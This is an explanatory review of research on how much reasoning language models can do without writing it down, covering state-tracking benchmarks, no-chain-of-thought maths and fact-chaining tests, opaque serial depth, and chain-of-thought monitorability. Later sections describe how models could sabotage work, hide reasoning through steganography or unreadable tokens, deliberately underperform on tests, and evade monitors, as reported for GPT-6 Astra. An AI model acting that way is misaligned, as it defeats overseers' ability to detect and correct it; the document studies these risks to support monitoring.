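*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) compares four levels of difficulty. The model reads a list of variable assignments and must work out each variable's final value. At the easiest level, each variable keeps its first value. At the second, new values can replace old ones. At the third, a variable's new value can depend on its current one, as in x = x + 5. At the hardest, variables can swap values, which includes permutation tracking.

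Transformers with 275 million parameters, trained on lists of 8 to 256 assignments, learned the two easiest levels at those lengths but never fully learned the hardest. Pretrained models with 7 billion parameters did well at the easiest level, reached about 90% at the second and performed at chance at the hardest, even on short lists. The theory predicts this order of difficulty. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that transformers still fail at permutation tracking when it is written as program code, while some recurrent networks succeed.

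The exact limits match the results much less well. Even a low-precision transformer can in theory handle the easiest level at any length, but transformers with rotary position encoding, a common way of representing position, began to fail at about ten times their training length, and those with no position encoding failed soon after passing their training length. Some recurrent networks did better than expected. An earlier theorem implied that one type could not compute parity, but it assumed exact arithmetic. The new paper shows that rounding makes parity possible. Results for the pretrained models also depended heavily on whether the same problem was presented as a list of variables or as a spreadsheet.

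Four commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, did well at the two easier levels but scored at chance at the two harder ones on inputs of 10,000 to 64,000 tokens. Reasoning models could in principle have written down every change, so this result doesn't show a single-pass limit.

The theory's most accurate threshold so far is for the number of layers a model needs. Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025), in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, proved that deeper C-RASP programs can do more than shallower ones. Their predictions matched the depth that transformers without position encoding needed to generalise on one family of tasks.

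The theory correctly predicts the direction of several effects. Writing out steps helps models when each step depends on the last, and models tend to fail on longer inputs when a task has no C-RASP program. The theory also ranks many tasks correctly by difficulty, although pretraining can change the order on short inputs. It doesn't predict the input length at which a particular model will fail, and that length can change by a factor of hundreds when the model represents position differently.

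## How much can today's models work out without writing anything down?

Researchers can directly measure how hard a problem a particular model can solve in a single pass by making it answer immediately and seeing which problems it gets right.

### Competition maths without any working

Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, compiled 907 fairly easy competition problems. About 600 come from MATHCOUNTS, an American middle-school contest, and most of the rest from Hungarian high-school contests. One problem is to count the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles together in pairs. The prompt included ten example problems with only numerical answers and instructions to reply the same way. For Anthropic's Claude models, Greenblatt also began the reply with "Answer:", which left no room for written reasoning before the answer.

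In some runs the prompt gives the problem five times. In others it adds filler tokens, usually the numbers from 1 to 300.

| Model | Problem given once | Problem given five times | Problem plus filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27% | 31% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37% | 42% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 51% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47% | 54% | 53% |

The gains come from the extra tokens, not the wording of the prompt. When Opus 4.5 was told to expect filler but given none, its accuracy stayed at 46%. Dots and Latin placeholder text worked about as well as counting. Pfau and colleagues' small models could use dots only after training on specially designed examples, so it is a little surprising that large commercial models can use them at all. Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, is the earliest model for which Greenblatt found a measurable gain, which came from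 repeating the problem.

Greenblatt also tested randomly generated arithmetic with five to seven operations, such as

(77 − (−56)) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × (−68))),

where // means division rounded down. Seeing each expression ten times raised Opus 4.5 from 47% to 60% and Gemini 3 Pro from 53% to 68%. Filler was less dependable: it helped Opus 4.5 almost as much as repetition did, but it cut Gemini 3 Pro's score to 32%. Greenblatt cautions that the gains on competition problems could come entirely from better arithmetic.

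### Turning accuracy into minutes

An accuracy score depends on how many hard problems the test happens to contain. A time horizon is easier to compare, because it relates a model's success rate to the time people need. Greenblatt takes the method from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a 2025 paper. It fits a curve of the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where p(t) is the chance that the model solves a problem that takes a person t minutes, and b controls how quickly success falls off. The number h is the 50% time horizon, since p(h) = 1/2.

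Suppose a model solves 80% of one-minute problems and 20% of 16-minute problems. Then (1/h)^b = 1/4 and (16/h)^b = 4. Dividing the second equation by the first gives 16^b = 16, so b = 1 and h = 4 minutes. Real results don't fit the curve exactly, so researchers pick the h and b that fit best.

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on Greenblatt's problems. Its horizon was about 2.4 minutes when each problem was given once and 3.3 minutes when each was given five times. Opus 4.5 had the same horizons. Greenblatt found that repetition lengthens the horizon by a factor of about 1.3 in nearly every model that benefits from it, so it looks more like a one-time gain than a source of continuing growth.

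These figures allow a rough estimate of how quickly the horizon doubles. For Opus 4.5, repetition adds six percentage points and lengthens the horizon from 2.4 to 3.3 minutes, a little under half a doubling. Opus 4 came out in May 2025 and Opus 4.5 in November, and their scores with repetition differ by nine points. If each point lengthens the horizon by the same proportion, that is about 0.7 of a doubling in six months, or one doubling every nine months. But this estimate uses only two models from one company, and Opus 4.6 then showed no improvement.

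More recent models may do better. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes improved mathematical reasoning, but improvements in written reasoning don't necessarily carry over to immediate answers. GPT-5.2, for example, is newer than Opus 4 but scored ten points lower on Greenblatt's problems.

### How much to trust the minutes

A model may answer correctly because it has seen the problems before. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 could immediately answer 80% to 90% of problems from several standard sets, including past papers of the AIME, a hard American high-school maths contest. Its success rate on these sets did not depend on the problems' difficulty, which is strong evidence of memorisation. Anthropic likewise attributes Opus 4.6's high score on the 2025 AIME without reasoning to leaked answers, since most of those problems take experienced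 people at least ten minutes.

Greenblatt's own problem set looks much less contaminated. The success rate falls smoothly as the problems get harder, and results on the roughly 40 problems that date from after the models' training data ends are not very different from results on the rest. Greenblatt still thinks some contamination is plausible.

A bigger weakness is that the solution times are Opus 4.5's estimates for a typical AIME qualifier, not measurements of real students. If every estimate is twice the true time, the horizon is also twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time is unaffected. If the estimates are less accurate for harder problems, both numbers are off. Greenblatt doubts that estimates below half a minute mean much, and so leaves out the weakest models.

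Even perfect timings would measure the total work a person does, not the number of steps that must happen in order. Two problems rated at three to four minutes illustrate the difference. The octopus problem takes at most three multiplications, since the answer is 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105, and a model may have memorised the number of ways to pair up eight things. Opus 4.5 got it right. Another problem asks how many three-digit palindromes are multiples of 11. There are only 90 three-digit palindromes, and a parallel machine could check them all at once, but Opus 4.5 got it wrong. Two problems don't prove much, but they suggest that a three-minute horizon doesn't correspond to any particular number of consecutive steps.

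The arithmetic test is better in this respect because anyone can count the steps. In the expression above, the longest chain has five operations: multiply, divide, multiply, subtract, subtract. Opus 4.5 solves more than half of the expressions in that set when shown each one several times, so it can sometimes do about five dependent operations without writing anything.

### Chaining facts

The steps can also be counted in questions that link several facts. For example, "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" requires two lookups, or hops. The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 before it can look up element 86, which is radon.

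This ability is easy to overestimate. A model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born might correctly answer "United States" just because her name often appears near those words. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues) therefore excludes questions whose subject and answer may have appeared together in training. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni and colleagues, 2024) instead trained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models couldn't combine two invented facts without writing out the intermediate answer, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one.

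Greenblatt's follow-up, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), uses real facts and tries to remove the shortcuts. Its questions link topics that rarely occur together, such as atomic numbers and Nobel prizes, and always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%. The table gives accuracy with filler, followed by accuracy without it in brackets where the post reports both. For GPT-4, the table gives the best result from any of the prompts.

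| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% (17%) | 7% (5%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% (46%) | 34% (18%) |

With four hops, every model scored at or near chance. The Gemini results are less certain than the others because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of its replies and marked an answer wrong if the service returned any reasoning, but there is a small chance the model sometimes reasoned without the service reporting it.

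Looking up facts in parallel is much easier for models than looking them up in sequence. When Greenblatt asked for the sum of two facts, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, Opus 4.5 was right 86% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 89%. When the question asked instead for the element whose atomic number equals the sum, Opus 4.5's accuracy fell to 7% and Gemini 3 Pro's to 36%. The harder question adds only one lookup, but the model can't do it until it has computed the sum. One would expect this pattern if the number of layers limits how many dependent steps a model can take.

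In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would keep struggling to combine facts without a chain of thought, and he posed one question of each kind as a test for 2026. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both answered the easier question correctly in all 128 attempts. On the harder one, Gemini 3 Pro was correct 80% of the time with filler and 20% without it, while Opus 4.5 failed every time.

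### The gap between immediate and written answers

Opus 4.5 scored 91% on the competition problems when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, and 45% when it answered immediately. A score of 91% is too close to perfect to give a meaningful time horizon with reasoning. In its April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says the model's maths horizon with a chain of thought is "much higher" than without one, but redacted the details.

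The gap has probably been growing. On software tasks, where models can reason in writing and use tools, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. That is somewhat faster than the nine-month doubling time estimated above for immediate answers to maths problems, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

On word problems from the GSM8K benchmark, writing out steps helped three newer models more than an older one. Kurtulush cites a 2021 experiment in which a model with 6 billion parameters solved 5% of the problems directly and 21% with written steps, so writing multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 5. In the three newer open models that Kurtulush tested, it multiplied the odds by between 17 and 34. Training may explain part of the difference, since developers now train models heavily on written solutions.

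In its February sabotage report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic cited the maths tests, among other evidence, for its judgement that the model's unwritten reasoning was probably too weak to work out a complex sabotage plan repeatedly without detection. Anthropic made a similar argument for Mythos Preview in the April update, and also tested whether the model's written reasoning hid anything. Replacing that reasoning with a paraphrase on maths problems didn't hurt performance, so the model probably wasn't storing extra information in its choice of words. Anthropic acknowledges that it has no broad assessment of which sabotage-related tasks models can do without written reasoning. Maths and trivia are convenient to test because the answers are short, but success at them is only indirect evidence about planning.

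### What could make immediate answers better

Adding layers would be the most direct way to increase how much a model can work out without writing anything down. In the constructions for regular languages described earlier, four to eight extra layers are enough to double the length of input a model can handle. Companies rarely publish how many layers their commercial models have, so outsiders can't check how much of the progress so far came from depth. Depth can't explain all of it, because Opus 4.5 is better than Opus 4 at maths without written reasoning but worse at chaining facts, and a difference in depth alone should have moved both scores in the same direction.

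Models can also make better use of the layers they have. Trained networks already learn to merge steps in pairs when they track permutations, and the results with filler suggest that large models have learned to spread work over spare positions. Such improvements help only when a problem has a parallel solution.

Memorised results let a model skip steps. A model that has read "the 17th US president" next to "Andrew Johnson" often enough can treat the phrase as another name for him, so it needs one lookup instead of two to find that president's birthday. Greenblatt avoided such phrases for this reason. A model that has memorised many products, common sums and standard counting results could similarly do a five-step calculation in two or three steps. This would lengthen its time horizon even if it could do no more consecutive steps than before.

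Knowing the facts better also seems to matter a great deal. On two-hop questions about facts that Greenblatt considered more prominent, Opus 4 scored 52%, compared with 31% on the ordinary questions, although Gemini 3 Pro did slightly worse than on the ordinary ones. In another test, the prompt contained a table of all the facts needed for each hop, so the model only had to match strings. When the prompt repeated the material, Opus 4.5 got two and three hops right every time and four hops more than 75% of the time. It evidently has enough layers for four lookups in a row when the facts are in the prompt, so its failures on the ordinary questions must come largely from the difficulty of recalling facts from its weights partway through a pass.

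## Must dangerous reasoning appear in the chain of thought?

Secretly sabotaging a research project presumably takes many more steps that each depend on the last than a model can manage without writing anything down, so the model might have to write part of its plan where a monitor can read it. Korbak and colleagues base much of their case for monitoring on this idea.

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model might reason in writing. It may tend to, which they call propensity, or it may be unable to do the task otherwise, which they call necessity. Training can change a propensity, and a model trying to avoid detection might suppress it. Necessity should hold even then. Monitors have caught models writing things like "Let's hack" before misbehaving, but they say it is unclear how much of this success comes from necessity.

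The argument from necessity has four premises:

1. Between one written token and the next, a transformer can do only a limited number of consecutive steps.
2. The dangerous task takes more consecutive steps than that.
3. The model therefore has to pass intermediate results through written tokens.
4. A person or a monitor can understand what those tokens mean.

Expressivity theory supports the claim that a transformer can perform only a limited number of sequential steps in a forward pass and must write down any reasoning that exceeds this limit. The number of steps a dangerous task takes has to be measured. Expressivity theorems also can't establish whether the written tokens are readable, because that depends on training.

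### Counting the steps between two tokens

The theorems about single passes describe how depth grows with input length, so they don't give a number for any particular model. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines such a number, opaque serial depth, which is roughly the length of the longest computation a model can do between points that a person can read.

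The definition treats a neural network as a circuit whose wires carry real numbers. A gate may combine two numbers by an operation such as addition, multiplication or taking the larger one. It may also apply a function to a single number, provided the function consists of smooth (technically, analytic) pieces. If f is the function that the network computes with its trained weights, then

Depth(f) = min_C max_P length(P),

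where C ranges over the circuits that compute f, and P over the paths from an input of C to an output. The number of gates in C may grow only polynomially with the number of weights. Without this restriction, a giant lookup table would make almost any computation look shallow.

To apply this to a language model, one first marks the values that a person can read, which for an ordinary chain of thought are the tokens. Each readable value u is a function f_u of the readable values that feed into it with no other readable value in between. The opaque serial depth is then

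max_u Depth(f_u).

For a standard transformer, this is the depth of one pass over the longest input the model accepts. A chain of 10,000 tokens doesn't increase it, because the count restarts at every token.

Finding the shallowest circuit is usually intractable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore take the network as its designers built it and count the gates along the longest path, which gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. Their small example has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and the hidden units then replace negative sums with zero.

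| Part of the network | Multiply | Add | Replace negatives | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Adding four numbers takes two rounds because each gate adds only two at a time. The total is 9.

Under the literal definition, though, the true depth of this network is 1. Once the weights are fixed, the network computes a piecewise linear function from one number to another, and the definition allows any such function as a single gate. The example is a special case because it has only one input, but it shows how far an upper bound can be from the true value.

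The same method gives these bounds for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google:

| Model | Layers | Longest input | Upper bound on depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 32,768 tokens | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 128,000 tokens | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 128,000 tokens | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 128,000 tokens | 11,662 |

In the smallest model, 22 layers attend only to the most recent 512 tokens and contribute 169 gates each. The other four layers attend to the whole text and contribute 181 gates each at the maximum length. Reading a token and producing the output scores adds 48 gates. Doubling the length of the text would add only eight gates, so the bound depends mainly on the number of layers.

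The limit on steps between tokens rises slowly. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the depth of open models has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of weights they use per token. By its calculation, depth will grow about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years, if training compute continues to increase fivefold each year. The limit is therefore real and fairly stable, as long as developers keep to standard transformers.

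### Why the bound rules out so little

Proving that a model must write something down would require a task that provably takes more consecutive gates than the model has. The Gemma figures only loosely bound how many consecutive gates the model has, and they don't show how many any task needs.

Much of the depth has little to do with reasoning. Of the 169 gates in one of the smaller layers of Gemma 3 1B, 82 belong to normalisation. Sheffield and colleagues give a more extreme example from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger open model. About 12,200 gates of its depth come from a procedure that repeatedly rescales sets of 16 numbers and uses no learned weights. The researchers consider this a flaw in the measure.

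The count also depends on what a single gate may do. Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, let a gate compute any function of two 32-bit values. One gate can then multiply two numbers by fixed weights, add the results and replace a negative total with zero. With these gates, they bound the count for Gemma 3 1B at 1,954, less than half the earlier figure. They also limit circuits to 10²⁶ gates, because "polynomial" has no definite meaning for a single network of fixed size.

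The true depth may be far below even 1,954. The only easy lower bound is 15. Each gate has two inputs, so if the next token can depend on all 32,768 tokens of a full-length input, a circuit needs at least 15 rounds to combine them.

Five cups can be rearranged in only 120 ways, so one of Redwood's gates can easily merge two rearrangements into one. A circuit can therefore track 1,024 moves at a depth of 10, and any list that fits within the limit of 10²⁶ gates at a depth of 87. This means the bound of 1,954 can't be used to show that Gemma 3 1B would ever need to write anything down for this task, although trained transformers fail at it on quite short lists. The bound is uninformative here partly because counting depth in two-input gates doesn't distinguish TC0 from NC1. Adding up n numbers takes about log n rounds, as does merging n moves.

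Trained models also use their depth far less efficiently than an ideal circuit would. By Redwood's count, no open chain-of-thought model has a depth above 17,000, and Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Opus 4.5 probably has a depth of thousands of gates, but it can do only about five arithmetic operations in a row without writing out its steps. Direct tests are a better guide to what a model can do without writing, but opaque serial depth is more useful for comparing designs because developers can calculate it before training.

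### A comparison that mostly counts layers

Such comparisons need care. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that calculates the bound from a model's code in a few seconds. Its results were about 28% higher than their hand calculations. They used it to compare Gemma 3 12B with a mixture-of-experts model that uses a similar number of weights per token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many alternative sub-networks, and each token uses only a few of them.

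| | Mixture-of-experts model | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 28 | 48 |
| Length of the vectors | 2,048 | 3,840 |
| Input length | 512 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
| Depth by the program's count | 4,096 | 11,268 |
| Depth per layer | 146 | 235 |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that mixture-of-experts models probably have lower depth than ordinary ones, though the two models they compare also differ in several other ways. Input length has little effect on depth. The hand-derived formula for Gemma 3 12B gives a depth of 8,482 + 16 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so shortening the text from 128,000 tokens to 512 removes only 128 gates.

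The number of layers matters much more. If Gemma 3 12B had 28 layers and nothing else changed, the program's count would fall to about 6,570, which accounts for roughly two-thirds of the difference. Shorter vectors explain some of the rest, and so may Gemma's extra normalisation steps if the other model lacks them.

The conclusion still has a sensible argument behind it. Experts sit side by side, so a developer can add weights by adding experts instead of layers, which would keep depth low for a model of a given size. Showing that experts themselves reduce depth would require comparing two models with the same number of layers, vector length and input length.

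### Which harms need long reasoning?

Theory offers some support for the idea that dangerous tasks need many consecutive steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 result by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis about planning when actions have uncertain consequences. If a widely held conjecture is true, circuits of low depth can't solve this planning problem in general. However, the result concerns worst cases as the problem grows. A model planning sabotage faces one situation of a fixed size, can settle for a plan that is good enough, and may have been trained on text about similar plans.

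Sheffield and colleagues argue more informally that some tasks seem to need long reasoning, such as setting up an unauthorised copy of a model inside a company, or performing well in training to gain power later. They say a model could consider many strategies in parallel but might eventually have to develop one and revise it. This is plausible, but they don't estimate how many dependent steps it would take.

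Some harmful behaviour clearly needs very little reasoning. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) mentions letting an applicant's membership of a protected group affect how a model assesses their CV, telling users what they want to hear, and behaving slightly differently in tests than in real use. Deliberately failing a test is probably another example, since the model only has to recognise the test and give a worse answer.

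Training can also replace a long plan with a short rule. Suppose a model has learned to leave out a security check whenever it writes code that handles passwords. It can follow this rule without working out why leaving out the check is useful or how to avoid attention. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, therefore makes its strongest claims about reasoning that goes beyond what training has deeply reinforced.

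Developers can sometimes make misbehaviour harder. METR points out that a model may be able to lie in a single forward pass, but if investigators question two copies separately, both have to settle on the same lie. That may take enough reasoning to show up in the chain of thought.

Korbak and colleagues call it an open question whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. They think many do, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, but they expect more exceptions as people trust AI systems with higher-stakes work. A system that already controls something important can do damage with a single bad decision.

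### What the model has to write down

If a task needs more steps than one forward pass provides, a standard transformer has to send some intermediate result through tokens. This follows from the architecture and doesn't depend on a conjecture.

However, the tokens may be outside the chain of thought. A model can put an intermediate result in a saved note or a message to another agent. Sheffield and colleagues count such text as readable too, but a monitor that sees only one agent's chain would miss it. A model with access to a computer can also write a ten-line program that runs for a million steps, and the intermediate results need never appear in the text.

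A more serious gap is that even when a task is hard enough that the model must write out some of its work, the incriminating part may not appear. Suppose a model writes a thousand lines of code and deliberately leaves one flaw in them. Designing the program may take a long chain of thought, which a monitor will see, but choosing to omit one check may take only a few steps, which the model can do in a single pass. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a chain could contain only harmless-looking reasoning even on a hard task.

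The argument is therefore strongest when the harmful part of a task is also the difficult part. Finding a way to copy a model's weights past several security measures might be an example, because the necessary steps would reveal their purpose to a monitor that could follow them.

### Nothing in the architecture makes the text readable

In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) object to treating the chain of thought as an explanation. They compare the model to a person who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word to a whiteboard between resets. The whiteboard has to hold whatever the person needs to continue, but it doesn't have to show how the person reached each result. It may also contain abbreviations that nobody else understands.

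In the sequence of Catalan numbers, 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and so on, each number after the first is a sum of products of earlier ones. For example, 14 = 1×5 + 1×2 + 2×1 + 5×1. A program could compute the sequence by repeatedly reading the numbers so far and writing the next one. The program needs the written numbers to continue, but they don't reveal the rule.

The record can also be incomplete or misleading, even if the program works just as well as the original. A program that computes two numbers at a time and writes only the second would leave 1, 5, 42. Another could add 10 to every number before writing it and subtract 10 after reading it, leaving 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52.

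A similar trick works for transformers in general. If a model solves a task with readable reasoning, we can scramble the meanings of its reasoning tokens, so that it writes "river" where it used to write "seven" and reads "river" as "seven" on the next pass. This only requires rearranging the weights that connect tokens to vectors, plus a small addition that lets the model detect where its reasoning begins. The new model solves the task equally well, but its reasoning reads as nonsense. Any argument from expressivity alone would apply to both models, so it can't show that the reasoning is readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cite work showing that transformers can support steganography, which means hiding information in ordinary-looking text so that observers can't detect it.

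Chains of thought are readable because models learn from human writing before they learn to solve problems. To predict human text, a model has to use words roughly as people do, and it tends to keep using them that way in its own reasoning. Later training rewards correct answers, which gives the model a separate incentive to write whatever best helps it reach them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this incentive is still much weaker than the influence of human text, but that far more of this training could change that.

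A low opaque serial depth does not guarantee that the chain of thought is readable. Sheffield and colleagues count tokens as readable if the model first learned them from human-understandable material and nobody has directly modified the model to use them as a different kind of data. They count these tokens as readable even if ordinary training garbles the chain. They chose this rule so that developers could calculate depth in advance, and they recommend measuring readability separately.

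Levy and colleagues are right that the written steps are only part of the computation, though *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that almost a quarter of recent papers using chain of thought treat it as a way to interpret a model. But a monitor can work with much less than a full explanation. If the chain of thought includes "turn off logging, then copy the files", it reveals the plan however the model arrived at it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that a record of results differs from an explanation of the method, but they add that models often imitate written human reasoning, so in practice a chain of thought frequently provides both.

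### Can people read the reasoning that models need?

METR tested whether a model's chain of thought becomes more informative when the model needs it. The test built on Anthropic experiments that gave a model a question it had failed to answer, together with a clue to the answer. If the model then answered correctly without mentioning the clue, the researchers counted its reasoning as unfaithful, and this happened often.

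The original experiments had two weaknesses. The questions were multiple choice, so a model could succeed by guessing. When METR asked the same questions twice without clues, Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered 52 wrongly the first time and got 16 of those right the second time. The clues were also very simple, such as a line of data that gave the answer as "A". A model that can understand a clue at once doesn't need to write about it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) similarly argues that failing to mention a clue isn't enough to make reasoning unfaithful.

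METR switched to hard maths problems with whole-number answers and kept only those that a model had failed in all ten attempts. It wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was a fake note about a software update that gave the answer as 4,002 plus the length of a Latin phrase. To find out which clues required written reasoning, METR gave each model the clues without the maths problems and asked it to answer immediately. METR counted a clue as needing a chain of thought if the model succeeded at most 1% of the time.

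The results depend on the standard:

- **Mentioning the clue.** The models did not do this reliably, even when the clues were complex.
- **Showing the work.** Here a chain passed if it contained every major step in working out the clue, or if it mentioned the clue. Among 21,272 runs with clues that needed a chain, METR found only three plausible failures, and even those may have been labelling errors.
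- **Revealing that the model used a clue.** METR gave OpenAI's o3 the maths problem and the model's reasoning and answer, but not the clue. It detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that didn't.

This is good evidence that people can read the calculations a model needs to write down, but weaker evidence that the chain of thought will show why the model is doing them. Under the looser standard, a chain passes as long as it shows the arithmetic, even if it gives a dream as the source of the clue.

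The need to reason in the chain of thought also can't be the main reason that detection worked so well, because o3 still caught about 99% of runs with clues that the models could understand at once. On very hard problems, a correct answer without a proper derivation may have been suspicious in itself. The runs with and without clues also used different prompts and problem sets, which could have made them easier to tell apart. And even with 96.2% of harmless responses cleared, only about one flag in forty would be correct if one response in a thousand were harmful.

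METR describes its setup as unnatural. The models ignored many clues more than 85% of the time, so METR used a prompt that pushed them to use the clues. Clue use under such a prompt is a poor proxy for misbehaviour that a model has reason to hide.

Later research has broadened the measurements. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, from December 2025, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI developed three types of test, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe:

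| Type of test | What the monitor has to infer from the chain of thought |
|---|---|
| Intervention | Whether researchers made a particular change to the prompt |
| Process | Which reasoning steps the model used to reach a correct answer |
| Outcome property | Whether the response has some property |

These tests measure whether a monitor can answer a specific question, so a chain of thought can score well without being a complete explanation. According to *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), Guan and colleagues found that the length of the reasoning was an important factor in monitorability, and other research found that it was higher on tasks that require multi-step computation. Both findings fit the argument from necessity, although longer reasoning could also help by giving the monitor more to read.

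*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) found that the reasoning of several leading models on hard benchmarks was generally easy to follow and complete enough for a reader to reach the same answer. The paper measures how models write by default and recommends separate tests of models that are trying to evade a monitor.

OpenAI ran tests of that kind on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and the results were less encouraging. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected and could sometimes get past monitors on sabotage tasks.

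OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text, and inferred that the risk "may largely be bounded to lower reasoning tasks". The success at deliberate underperformance is consistent with this, since failing on purpose should take little reasoning. But not finding hidden reasoning is limited evidence that none exists, because good steganography is designed to escape notice.

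Another result in the card is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's inference. OpenAI reports that Astra's monitorability is significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most output lengths, in a passage quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. If the problem affected only tasks that need little reasoning, we might expect the drop mainly in short outputs. A harmful decision that took few steps can still come with a long output, so the result doesn't strictly contradict the inference. The cause of the drop is unclear, but Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth may have contributed.

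## What happens if models reason in hidden states instead of text?

The argument that long reasoning must appear in text depends on the architecture. In a standard transformer, a result from the last layer can return to the first layer only through a written token. Some newer designs add another route by carrying a hidden state from one token to the next or by feeding the last layer's vector back into the first. These models can reason for longer without writing anything down.

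### How the depth limit changes

Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out how opaque serial depth grows in five kinds of system. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation between points a person can read. Let L be the number of layers, T the number of tokens and D the length of the vectors.

In a standard transformer, each layer adds up D numbers, which takes log₂ D rounds of pairwise addition. Attention also adds up contributions from T positions, which takes log₂ T rounds. One pass repeats these steps in each of its L layers, and the count of rounds restarts at every written token.

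A recurrent network replaces attention with a hidden state that it updates at each token. Each step on a path through the network goes up a layer or on to the next token, so a path through L layers and T tokens has at most L + T steps, each taking about log D rounds. This count doesn't restart when the model writes readable text, because the hidden state carries results forward along with the text.

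In a continuous latent chain of thought, the model uses the vector from its last layer as its next input instead of choosing a token. With C such steps, the whole network runs C times before the model writes any readable text.

The last column below uses 64 layers, 131,072 tokens, vectors of 4,096 numbers and 10,000 hidden thoughts.

| System | Depth, without constant factors | Example |
|---|---|---|
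| Standard transformer | L(log T + log D) | 64 × (17 + 12) = 1,856 |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D | 131,136 × 12 = 1,573,632 |
| Latent chain of thought | L × C × (log T + log D) | 64 × 10,000 × 29 = 18,560,000 |
| Unreadable memory that persists between queries | No limit in terms of L, T and D | – |
| Text diffusion, if people can read every draft | One pass of the network | 1,856, if the network is the transformer above |

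The formulas omit constant factors, so only the ratios are informative. The recurrent network's bound is about 850 times the transformer's, and the latent chain's is 10,000 times the transformer's.

Sheffield and colleagues approximate the gate count for one pass of a standard transformer as L × (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17), which is 5,248 here. At that rate, four hidden thoughts would total about 21,000 gates, more than for any open model that reasons in text.

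Persistent memory puts no fixed limit on hidden work, because a model can read a stored vector, do more work and store the result for next time. The total number of writes would give a limit, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect it to be too high to give any assurance. The same problem arises when a group of agents send each other vectors instead of text.

The depth of a text diffusion model stays low only if each round's draft counts as readable. If a monitor sees only the final text, a hundred rounds multiply the depth by a hundred. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also warn that readable drafts may not explain the reasoning the way a chain of thought often does.

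### Most recurrent layers are shallower than they look

The figure of 1.6 million is far too high for most recurrent language models in use today, because their updates are linear. A linear layer updates its state S by the rule

S_t = A_t S_{t−1} + B_t,

where the matrix A_t and the term B_t don't depend on the previous state. Two updates in a row give

S_2 = (A_2 A_1) S_0 + (A_2 B_1 + B_2),

which has the same form as a single update. A circuit can therefore merge neighbouring updates in pairs, as with moves of the cups, and 131,072 updates take 17 rounds. If each merge takes about 12 steps, 64 layers have a depth of about 13,000, or seven times the transformer's figure. This fits Sheffield and colleagues' finding that Kimi-K3, a large open model with recurrent layers, has significantly more depth per layer than standard transformers.

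Some linear designs don't even leave TC0, the class of constant-depth circuits that can count. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, proved this for S4 and Mamba, two state-space models that engineers developed as faster alternatives to transformers. Their proof writes the state as a sum over all earlier tokens:

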